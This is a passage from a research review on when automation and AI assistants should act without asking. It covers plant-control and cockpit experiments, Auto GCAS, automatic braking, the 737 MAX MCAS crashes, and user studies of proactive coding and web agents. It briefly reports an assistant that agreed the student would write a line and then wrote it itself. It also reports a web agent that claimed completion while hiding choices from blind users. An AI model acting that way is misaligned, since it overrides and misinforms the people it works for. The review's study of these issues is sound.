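| Software proposes, person confirms | 14.8 s | 7.0 s |
| Person delegates parts of the plant | 8.6 s | 11.9 s |
| Automatic | 5.3 s | 16.7 s |

(Average time with a reading out of range, in the two minutes after notice of an order change and in the minute after a fault.)

Delegation showed the same trade-off, coming second on order changes and third on faults. In an earlier version with 101 students, the researchers found no difference between delegation and confirming proposals, but those students had only an hour with the plant and many lost control of it.

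The table may exaggerate how slowly people noticed faults. Participants had to switch an automated pump to manual before they could correct it, a step that those already working by hand could skip. Le Blanc and colleagues also report no significance tests, and performance varied widely between participants.

Requiring consent looks better here than in the experiment with airline pilots, who approved many proposals they should have refused. After a fault, participants who had been confirming corrections did almost as well as those working by hand. Perhaps approving occasional corrections kept them looking at the tanks, even if they didn't judge each proposal carefully. Confirming helped less with order changes, where it saved only about four seconds.

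Which arrangement is best overall depends on how common faults are and how much harm they do. If there are nine order changes for every fault, the total time out of range is 173 seconds by hand, 140 with confirmation, 89 with delegation and 64 with full automation. Automation is better than confirmation unless a second out of range after a fault does about nine times as much harm as a second after an order change, which it might in a chemical plant. With email, a message that discloses something confidential to a client can easily do more than nine times the harm of a late reply, while a misfiled newsletter does almost none. The calculation therefore has to be done for each kind of task, and the trade-off does not justify less automation everywhere.

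Participants rated delegation as feeling the most stable and leaving them the most spare attention, but they recovered from faults more slowly with it than when they worked by hand or confirmed proposals. Someone who likes delegating to an agent and feels in control may be no better prepared for its mistakes.

### Giving the task back for a while

Most research on adaptive automation is about when a machine should take over work. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether it should sometimes give work back. Participants flew a simulated aircraft in three 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout. Automation monitored the engine gauges, and participants had to catch its failures.

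For one group, the engine task returned to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of what the participant had been doing. This was in practice a schedule, though the researchers called it "model-based". In a second group, the task returned to manual control at the same point only if the participant had been detecting too few failures. In the control groups, it stayed automated for the whole 90 minutes.

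Every group was bad at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, a ninth of the experiment. When the task became automatic again, both groups now detected significantly more failures.

People probably miss failures because they look at the gauges less when the engine task is automated. That task seldom seems to need attention, while the other two always need doing, and people don't find out when they have missed a failure. Doing the task by hand probably helps because it forces them to look again and reminds them what a faulty gauge looks like, and they keep some of the habit when the automation returns.

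The change may instead have made people more alert halfway through a dull experiment, or made them suspect that the researchers didn't trust the automation. The control groups had no interruption, so the comparison can't rule out either explanation. A group that paused for ten minutes, or received a warning that the automation sometimes failed, would have helped test these explanations.

It also matters that the manual task used the same gauges people later had to monitor, so ten minutes of manual work gave them practice at spotting what they would later need to spot. Writing your own email for a week doesn't give you practice at finding errors in an agent's email. An agent might give its user the same benefit by handing back the decision it could get wrong, for instance by showing the clash on Thursday and letting the user choose which appointment to move.

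These results support letting the machine or a schedule start changes in who does a task, for a reason separate from Rouse's argument about overload. An overloaded person at least feels overloaded, but the people who most need to take a task back have stopped watching the automation and have no reason to think anything is wrong, so they are unlikely to ask for the task.

The group that got the task back on a schedule improved as much as the group that got it back because of poor monitoring, and a schedule is much easier to build. An email agent would correct any mistake it knew about, such as choosing the wrong Thursday, so it could score its user's monitoring only on planted errors or on mistakes discovered later.

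Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) are looking for a different trigger for returning work to a person. In simulated air traffic control, they examined whether people's workload, fatigue and trust could predict how well they would detect conflicts if the automation failed. A system that could predict this would return work before someone became unable to cope. The timing matters because a person who is already busy may be both the least prepared for a failure and the least able to take on more work.

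A user could also decide on the practice in advance. For example, someone could agree in January that the agent will leave internal meetings to them one week in ten. They would make the choice while thinking clearly, and the agent would then only follow the schedule. This arrangement partly fits the definition of adaptable automation, since the person sets the rule but the machine carries out each change. Participants in the 1996 experiment didn't have this option and couldn't ask for the engine task back, so it is unknown whether people would keep to such a plan or cancel it in the first busy week.

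O'Hara and Higgins concluded from the limited research available that adaptive automation helps people recognise failures and recover from them. The experiments behind the trade-off don't show whether a person or a machine should start the automation, because they vary how much is automated and hold that amount fixed for a whole trial. Le Blanc's experiment let people delegate in one condition, but the machine never decided when to take over. A person who has just switched an agent on presumably knows that it is running, and may watch it more closely than someone whose agent started by itself. But people tend to hand over the tasks they trust a machine with, and they may check those tasks least. An experiment with yoked controls could separate these two effects if both partners in each pair then faced the same unannounced error.

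## Evidence from aircraft and cars that take control

In most of the laboratory experiments, participants who lost control at a bad moment lost only points. Some fighter jets, airliners and cars have systems that take control without the pilot's or driver's approval when people's lives depend on the result. One such system in fighter jets and one in cars have good safety records, but one in airliners contributed to two crashes.

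### How a fighter jet avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out, lose their sense of direction or fix their attention on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

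Since 2014 the Air Force has equipped F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. As Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe it, the system works as follows:

1. It locates the aircraft over a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
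4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the danger has passed.

The hardest part of designing Auto GCAS was deciding when it should act. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, but a height that is dangerous in a dive may be routine in level flight. The Auto GCAS engineers used time instead. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground.

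The 1.5 seconds also limits how inaccurate the system can be. If a jet is losing 200 metres of height a second and the map may be wrong by 50 metres (invented numbers), the system has to start the recovery a quarter of a second early to be safe. Its allowances for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre must total no more than 1.5 seconds, or pilots will find the recovery premature.

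The engineers ranked three rules for Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and last avoid the collision. Pilots can switch the system off, and Niedober and colleagues report that false alarms had led pilots to turn off earlier warning systems. A system that interfered with missions might therefore save fewer people than one that missed a few collisions.

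Pilots could also misread those systems' warnings or respond with the wrong manoeuvre. An unconscious pilot could not respond at all, so by Inagaki and Sheridan's formula a warning has no value in that case. A study for the US Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though several warning systems had been added.

### Saves and unneeded recoveries

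Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, says that testing covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the other main developer, now puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch said in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system, that it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also start installing it, on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

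Individual saves are persuasive because it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science describes two in Nevada, where Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet after the pilots blacked out. The Air Force Safety Center told the magazine that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. They might have woken without the pull-up, but Auto GCAS acts so late that they would have had almost no time to respond.

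The total of 10 saves is also plausible. The 34 crashes in the 13 years from 1992 average 2.6 a year, and the 10 saves in slightly under six years average about 1.7 a year. Only some F-16s had the system in the second period, so it may well have prevented most of the crashes those aircraft would have had. The comparison is rough because the number of aircraft and the kind of flying also changed.

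Lockheed Martin gives a count of saves but not of unneeded recoveries. The flight tests show that the engineers took great care to avoid unneeded recoveries, but a designer would need to know how many happen in service to work out how often the system is right when it acts. Unneeded recoveries also matter for safety, since a sudden pull-up can be dangerous when another aircraft is close by.

### What pilots think of it

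Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. The recovery also helped because it was the manoeuvre pilots learn in training. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that most of the pilots in the same project said they would be comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine acts and then informs the person.

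Eleven of the pilots drew how their trust in the system had changed relative to what it could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end with only slightly too little. The drawings are self-reports, so they don't show that the pilots relied on the system the right amount.

The interviews also revealed possible problems. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. Some thought it would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. Decision-makers had shown similar resistance, and some believed that these crashes happen only to bad pilots.

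Pilots disagreed most about a pair of arrowheads on the cockpit display, which move together and meet when the system takes over. Supporters said the arrowheads let pilots recover the aircraft themselves before the system did. Opponents worried that pilots would use them to judge how low they could safely fly. An early warning can therefore make a takeover less surprising but encourage people to go closer to the limit.

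Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that these pilots may have been unusually positive because they had spent a median of 2.5 years working with the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) provide a useful check in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, for which they interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of their field study. Those pilots generally liked the system, trusted it appropriately, and reported that activations did not harm its reputation. But the researchers found that the arrows could change how pilots flew.

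The pilot who flew lower is a small piece of evidence against Inagaki's view that people have little reason to rely on an emergency system. Knowing that a system is there can change how people behave, even if it never activates.

### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to track what is ahead. It estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing. If that time gets too short, the car usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently. The driver resumes control when the car has stopped or the danger has passed.

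A car can't always wait as long before taking control as pilots would like Auto GCAS to. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary one and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. At 15 metres a second (54 km/h) it needs 14 metres to stop, so it can wait until 0.9 seconds before impact to start braking. At 30 metres a second it needs 56 metres and has to start 1.9 seconds before impact. Swerving takes about the same time at either speed, so at high speed an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle when the car has to brake. The system must then either brake too early for that driver or brake too late to avoid the crash.

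Even so, cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). MITRE, a non-profit organisation, ran the study with car makers and the US road safety regulator, combining data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023. In a newer analysis, MITRE found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, but that figure is for the best-performing group of cars, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 49% average.

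Automatic braking for pedestrians and others outside vehicles did much less, reducing the relevant crashes by 9%. These systems also brake without asking the driver, so letting a machine act on its own isn't enough to produce a large benefit. Pedestrians are probably harder to detect than the back of a car, and they can step into the road too close to the car for it to stop in time.

Crash statistics are less informative about unnecessary braking. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, an analysis that counts only the striking car will miss the harm. In 2022 the US regulator began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected emergency braking, and in 2024 it widened the investigation to about 3 million. Complaints can't be used to calculate how often false braking happens, because many drivers never report it and some may mistake a justified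 stop for a false one. The regulator's 2024 rule on automatic braking included two tests for false activation, one in which a car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between two parked cars.

### Braking compared with warning

Most of these comparisons measure automatic braking and collision warnings together. FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports an earlier estimate of 49% from the same partnership, which compared cars that had both features with cars that had neither. Some of the benefit must come from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves.

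In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that only warn the driver of a collision with cars that also brake automatically. Cars with only the warning hit the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars with both did so 50% less often. Adding automatic braking therefore prevented about a third of the crashes that remained with the warning alone, reducing them from 73 to 50 for every 100 crashes without either feature.

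This comparison is the closest field evidence to a test of machine initiative, since both kinds of car detect the danger but only one brakes by itself. However, the two groups included different models, with different sensors and probably different drivers. A computer can also brake faster and harder than most people, so some of the gain may come from better braking rather than from not waiting for the driver.

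### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. In its original version it worked like this:

1. A vane near the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
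2. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control column.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS began again.

The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that vane read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

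Boeing had weakened the safeguards during development. The first design of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and it activated only if a second measurement, of the forces in a tight turn, also indicated an unusual manoeuvre. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the second condition.

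The pilots of Flight 610 did not know that MCAS existed. According to the US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, Boeing got the regulator's approval to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that the lack of guidance and training had made it harder for the crew to respond. Pilots learned of MCAS after the first crash, but this wasn't enough to prevent the second.

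MCAS was also hard to override. Pulling back on the column stops some unwanted tail movements on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. Pilots could cut the power to the tail's motor, as a different crew had done on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that would have raised the nose. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

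Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a mistaken activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms a failed vane would cause. On the real flights, the column shook to warn of a stall while the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

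The investigators also blamed factors other than MCAS. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including a wrongly calibrated replacement vane and poor coordination between the pilots. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the US board objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But if a system depends on people to correct it within seconds, their mistakes are also evidence about its design.

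### How the designs differed

| | Auto GCAS | Automatic emergency braking | Original MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Navigation data, terrain map and model of the aircraft | Camera, radar or both | One vane |
| Limit on its action | One recovery, until the path is clear | Braking until the car stops or the danger passes | 2.5 degrees at a time, with repeats |
| Disclosure | Arrows can show that it is about to act | Described in the car's manual, usually with a warning before braking | Left out of the pilots' manual |
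| Override | Pilot can override it or switch it off | Often by steering or pressing the accelerator | Switches paused it, and stopping it fully meant cutting power to the tail's motor |

In 2020 the US regulator approved a redesigned MCAS. It compares the readings from both vanes and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push the nose down further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for it. These changes address all four rows of the table, but Boeing made them together, so the later safety record can't show which mattered most.

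Sensing was probably the most important difference, since MCAS would not have activated on either flight if the sensor reading had been correct. But any sensor can fail, and the other three conditions determine what happens when one does. If MCAS had activated falsely only once, and the pilots had understood it and been able to stop it easily, they would probably have landed safely and reported a fault.

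### When the machine opposes the person

MCAS also worked against what the pilots were doing, as the autopilot did at Nagoya. In *Design and Evaluation of Steering Protection for Avoiding Collisions During a Lane Change* (2014), Makoto Itoh and Toshiyuki Inagaki used a driving simulator to test how drivers react to this kind of opposition. Hard protection, which overrode the steering, prevented collisions best, but drivers rated it less acceptable than milder versions that left the final decision to them.

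Auto GCAS can override a pilot at least as forcefully, yet pilots accept it, perhaps because of when it acts. The engineers designed it to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Almost no pilot who is 1.5 seconds from the last chance to avoid the ground wants to continue, so the system is unlikely to oppose a deliberate choice. A lane-change system has less opportunity to wait, because it has to stop the driver near the beginning of a manoeuvre that the driver has chosen.

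The participants in the steering experiment also had less experience with the system than the test pilots had with Auto GCAS. Drivers might accept the overriding version after it saved them from a real collision, or reject it completely after one false activation.

### When taking over without asking works

Auto GCAS and automatic braking both have a narrow goal that almost nobody disputes. They act when there is too little time to ask the operator, and Inagaki's theory gives the machine authority under the same condition. Their detection is good enough that people leave them switched on, and they return control within seconds. The Army aviators who had changes imposed on them in the laboratory could not count on getting a task back that quickly, because the software kept it until the workload score it calculated fell.

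The original MCAS met some of these conditions in principle. Its purpose was narrow, and each movement lasted no more than about ten seconds. But it could repeat the movement indefinitely, and the pilots could not agree with its purpose because they did not know about it. Designers therefore have to check how a system behaves when its sensors are wrong, as well as when it works as planned.

Most of an email agent's work isn't urgent enough to justify taking control, since a calendar clash can usually wait for an answer. A closer equivalent to Auto GCAS would be an agent that notices a password in a message to a stranger and holds the message for a minute. Few users would want the message to go, there is no time to ask once they have pressed "send", and a mistaken delay does little harm. The agent could then ask whether to send it. Rewriting the message or replacing it would be much harder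 to justify, because the user might dispute the new wording and could not take it back.

### What the record can't separate

These systems gave people a new capability and also decided when to use it. To isolate the effect of letting the machine decide, researchers would have to compare Auto GCAS with a button that performs the same recovery when the pilot presses it. A pilot who has blacked out can't press a button, so the machine's decision clearly matters in that case. When a pilot is distracted or disoriented, it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the machine's decision and how much from how well it flies the manoeuvre.

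The successful systems are also unusual. Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984 and spent three decades testing it before the Air Force put it into service, and they could define failure precisely as hitting the ground. A software company can release an agent after a few months of testing, for tasks where users disagree about what counts as a mistake. Auto GCAS shows that people will accept a machine that takes control without asking, but it provides little evidence about how often they should accept this from a less thoroughly tested one.

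## User studies of AI assistants that take the initiative

Auto GCAS doesn't have to work out what a pilot wants, because almost every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. In the older laboratory studies, experimenters also set the goal by giving participants their tasks, so the software only had to determine when someone needed relief from tracking a marker or watching gauges. Even if it took over the tracking at a bad moment, it was doing work that the task required.

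An assistant built on a language model also has to infer the user's goal. When a client asks to move Thursday's call, the user may want to move the call, move the medical appointment, or put the client off for a week. If an email agent acts at a good moment but misjudges the goal, the user has to discard a draft or undo a change.

As a made-up example, if an assistant has an independent 80% chance each of picking a good moment, inferring the right goal and doing the work properly, about 51% of its offers will be useful. If it already knew the goal, 64% would be useful.

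Goals are hard to infer even when people ask for help, and an agent that acts before any request has even less information to work with. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions with the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went.

Most of the controlled studies are about programming, where software can log every edit and test the result.

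### Speed and output

Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built a code editor with a GPT-4-based assistant that monitored what the programmer was doing. Six events could trigger the assistant, including the programmer running the program, pasting several lines, writing a comment or being idle for 30 seconds. It then sent a message, changed the code or stayed silent.

Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, with up to 30 minutes per program and a different version of the editor for each. The assistant responded only to requests in one version and was proactive in the other two. One of the proactive versions also showed the assistant's cursor and current activity, and attached conversations to particular lines of code.

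The students took just under 17 minutes per program on average, with no significant difference between versions. They dealt with each response faster in the proactive versions, taking about 19 seconds rather than 35. Pu and colleagues suggest that the help suited what the students were doing at the time. But the proactive assistant also sent many messages that merely acknowledged finished code, and these are quick to read whether or not they are useful.

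Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, found a clearer benefit. Sixty-five students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with a proactive one, both based on GPT-4o. The proactive assistant listed suggestions when the student paused, and immediately if the code produced an error. Each student tried one of three versions:

| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
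| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions, with a preview of the edited code | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were significant, but the study doesn't show that initiative caused them. Only the proactive assistant could read the student's code, and some students gave this as their reason for preferring it. Students could also press a button to request suggestions, so they started some of the "proactive" help themselves. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the code and make one of them wait for a request.

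### Disruption and awareness

The least popular version in Chen's experiment waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, and listed five at a time instead of three. Students tended to open more of its suggestions but copy fewer, and they called it distracting and annoying. They still passed more tests than with ordinary chat, so measuring only completed work would have missed the problem. The researchers also removed some of the instructions guiding this version's suggestions, so its suggestions may have annoyed students because they were worse as well as more frequent.

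Pu's students rated each version from 1 to 7:

| | Only on request | Proactive | Proactive, with visible activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the assistant was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than the one that waited. Awareness was significantly lower only in the proactive version without the visible cursor. Showing the assistant's activity may therefore help, but the two proactive versions did not differ significantly. Some students also found the extra display distracting.

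The Army aviators also knew more about what the software had automated when it asked them first. They answered questions that had right and wrong answers, whereas the students only reported how aware they felt.

Asking first is also useless if the assistant doesn't act on the answer. One student recalled that the assistant had asked which of them should write an import statement. The student offered to do it, and the assistant agreed but then wrote the line itself.

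### Understanding the code

Some of the students in Pu's study worried that they understood less of the code when the assistant took the initiative, and one felt less ownership the more proactive it was. The researchers didn't test how well the students understood their programs.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did test understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but both of their assistants waited for a prompt. The researchers asked 54 students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both assistants used GPT-4.1.

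The students then answered questions about their code without looking at it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. Finally, both groups had to add features to the game with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did only slightly better at adding features, although they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent group did worse. This adjustment may exaggerate the harm, because writing good starting code probably takes more skill with the chatbot than with the agent. The researchers had quizzed each student on background knowledge, but 12 questions can't fully measure skill.

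An assistant can therefore reduce understanding without taking any initiative, by doing more of the work. Students who pasted the task description into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. These habits may have caused the weaker understanding or resulted from it.

A proactive agent removes one more step because the user no longer has to put the request into words. It is unknown whether this reduces understanding further. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same edits and having only one group request them first.

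Students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well. Similarly, Le Blanc's participants liked delegating even though it slowed their recovery from faults.

### Which offers people accepted

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 interventions by the assistant across the two proactive versions. Students used 53% of them, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive.

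Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, counted offers in real work. Fifteen professional developers completed the study, using a code editor from the software company JetBrains on their own projects for five days. Its assistant made 229 offers to improve their code, and the developers opened about 48% of them. The rate depended on what had just happened:

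| Event before the offer | Offers | Opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer committed (saved a finished set of) changes | 155 | 52% |
| Developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
| Developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Offers after a commit probably did best because the developers were between tasks. This fits the earlier finding that interruptions between tasks cause fewer errors than interruptions during them.

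Developers dismissed 62% of the offers of help they received after rejecting an edit. Many of these developers seem to have already known what they wanted, though the designers had reasonably assumed that someone who rejects an edit still needs help. One developer said that the offers felt like advertising.

The students' assistant misread similar signals. It treated code comments as possible requests, but one student wrote them only as private notes. It treated selected text as something to explain or check, but some students selected text to help themselves concentrate. It also stepped in after long pauses because its designers took inactivity as a sign of low workload, when students were often thinking hard about a problem. This last error reflects the old difficulty of estimating workload, while the first two were mistakes about what the students wanted.

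Developers can open an offer that turns out to be wrong. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. In one case the assistant flagged repetition as a problem when the program needed it. Changing the timing of offers would not have prevented that mistake, because the assistant lacked information about why the developer had written the code that way.

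Kuo and colleagues found that developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion the assistant had offered, compared with 101 seconds for one they had requested. The researchers took this as a sign of efficiency, but the difference may arise because developers ask for help with harder problems. Two thirds of the developers said the offers helped them finish faster, but the study had no comparison group that worked without the offers.

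The share of offers that developers opened stayed stable over the five days, while the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. People who disliked the offers may have stopped using the editor, which would keep the share up. But eight participants chose to keep using the assistant after the required five days.

### Help with everyday life

An assistant can follow a schedule instead of guessing when to take the initiative. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students a planning agent called PITCH for two weeks. Each morning it asked about their plans, and each evening it referred back to their answers and asked how the day had gone.

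The fixed schedule produced 336 conversations, two a day for every student. Students accepted some suggestions, negotiated over others and corrected the agent's assumptions. At times they resisted or stopped engaging. The agent could be rigid, take its turn too early and promise too much. A fixed schedule therefore settles when to start a conversation but not what to say in it. All the students had a proactive agent throughout, so the study can't show whether they planned better than they would have with one that waited for them to start.

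The system in Yang, Xu and colleagues' *ProAgent* (2025) has no schedule and tries to notice needs throughout the day. It runs on smart glasses and a phone, and might show the next bus time as the wearer approaches a stop. It works as follows:

1. Cheap sensors track movement, location and sound continuously.
2. When these suggest that something relevant is happening, the system uses the camera more often.
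3. Software combines what the sensors pick up with the wearer's known preferences.
4. A model that handles both images and text decides whether to help, and which tools to use.

The camera must record selectively because constant recording uses too much power. In the researchers' tests, taking pictures less often did little harm when the wearer was still, but could miss important events when they were moving. Such an assistant can therefore fail before it tries to infer the wearer's goals, for example because the camera didn't capture a bus stop.

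Yang and colleagues also tested existing language and vision models on recorded situations. The models offered help nobody needed and missed moments when people did need it. ProAgent predicted the need for help up to 27.7% more accurately than earlier systems. In a user study, 17 of 20 participants (85%) were satisfied with it and willing to use it in daily life. These opinions are encouraging, but they come from few people and don't show how often the help was wrong or how much attention it took.

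### Returning a decision to the user

An agent can also take the initiative by pausing a task the user started and handing a decision back. The agent chooses when to pause, and it returns a single choice because it doesn't know what the user prefers. This differs from handing back a whole task to keep someone attentive.

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first studied how four blind or low-vision people used an agent that operates websites. The participants gave it 638 instructions over a week. Of the tasks the agent could carry out, 19% were missing necessary details and 13% had several options that fitted the instruction. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings.

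A sighted user might have noticed the other bottles on the screen, but a blind user may never learn that there was a choice, so a right to object is of little use. The agent also reported completing 84% of the feasible tasks, and such a report can hide decisions the user would have wanted to make.

The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. At each step, a model writes questions about what the user might want and tries to answer them from the instruction, the web page and the agent's actions so far. If the model can't answer an important question, Morae stops and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

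In a study with ten blind or low-vision people, participants completed more tasks with Morae than with OpenAI's Operator or an agent that never paused. Their choices also matched their preferences better, and they felt more in control. Some of the advantage over Operator may have come from Morae's accessible forms and spoken feedback.

This is good evidence for pausing, because the choices were about people's own preferences, which only they could settle. But someone who doesn't care about flavour would find the question a nuisance, so the evidence doesn't support pausing at every choice. The agent still has to weigh the value of asking against the interruption, as in Horvitz's rule.

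Sometimes the user doesn't know enough to start the exchange. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind participant searching for a stain on a blanket, first with a voice agent that could see through a phone's camera and then with a sighted volunteer over the phone. Unlike the agent, the volunteer started new actions in response to what the camera showed. Waiting for a question works badly here because the participant couldn't tell when the stain came into view. A single case can't show how common this problem is.

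### Testing agents on simulated users

AI developers can't run a user study for every new model, so they also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) built one from recordings of software developers at work, whereas an earlier benchmark used activity generated by a language model. Recordings show what real people did, but not how they would have responded to an agent's offers.

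*Proactive Agent Research Environment*, or PARE (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a second language model to simulate a phone user. The simulated user has to open apps and move from screen to screen, as a person would, and sees only shortened notifications. The assistant can read everything and use every app directly. In one example, the user has a half-finished shopping list, and a roommate writes that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant should connect the roommate's message to the shopping list.

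PARE divides the assistant into two parts. The observing part infers the user's goals, but it can only read information, wait or make a proposal. If the user accepts a proposal, the executing part takes over. It can change things in any app, and it works until it has finished or finds the task impossible. Control then returns to the observing part. The software therefore stops the assistant from changing anything without the user's consent.

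The researchers tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on 143 tasks, four times each. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Proposals accepted | Proposals made too early | Tasks completed | Tasks completed all four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 17.8% | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 18.3% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 23.4% | 37.4% | 17.5% |
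| Qwen 3 4B | 63.7% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.6% | 74.7% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

("Too early" means that the simulated user went to look for more information before deciding. Some of these proposals later succeeded.)

Newer models would probably do better than those tested. Qwen's proposals were nearly as acceptable as Gemini's, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks. It often inferred what the user wanted but failed to do it. Gemma mostly failed by proposing things before the user had read the relevant message. Early proposals like these were seldom useful later. Even with Claude, the simulated user eventually accepted only 30% of them, and in most other cases the simulation ended before the user decided.

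The acceptance rates are weaker evidence of how real people would respond, because Nathani and colleagues instructed the simulated user to be strict and to reject proposals that were vague or misunderstood the situation. Real people can be much less careful, as Olson and Sarter's pilots were. PARE can help measure how good an agent's proposals are, but it would overestimate how well asking for consent protects a busy person from bad ones.

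Studies with simulated users can't measure workload either. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired, divide their attention or differ in how much they trust the assistant. An unwanted proposal uses up part of a simulated user's turn, but it may make a real user lose track of what they were doing. A language model could fill in the NASA-TLX, but its ratings wouldn't measure anyone's effort.

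### Timing and permission over several days

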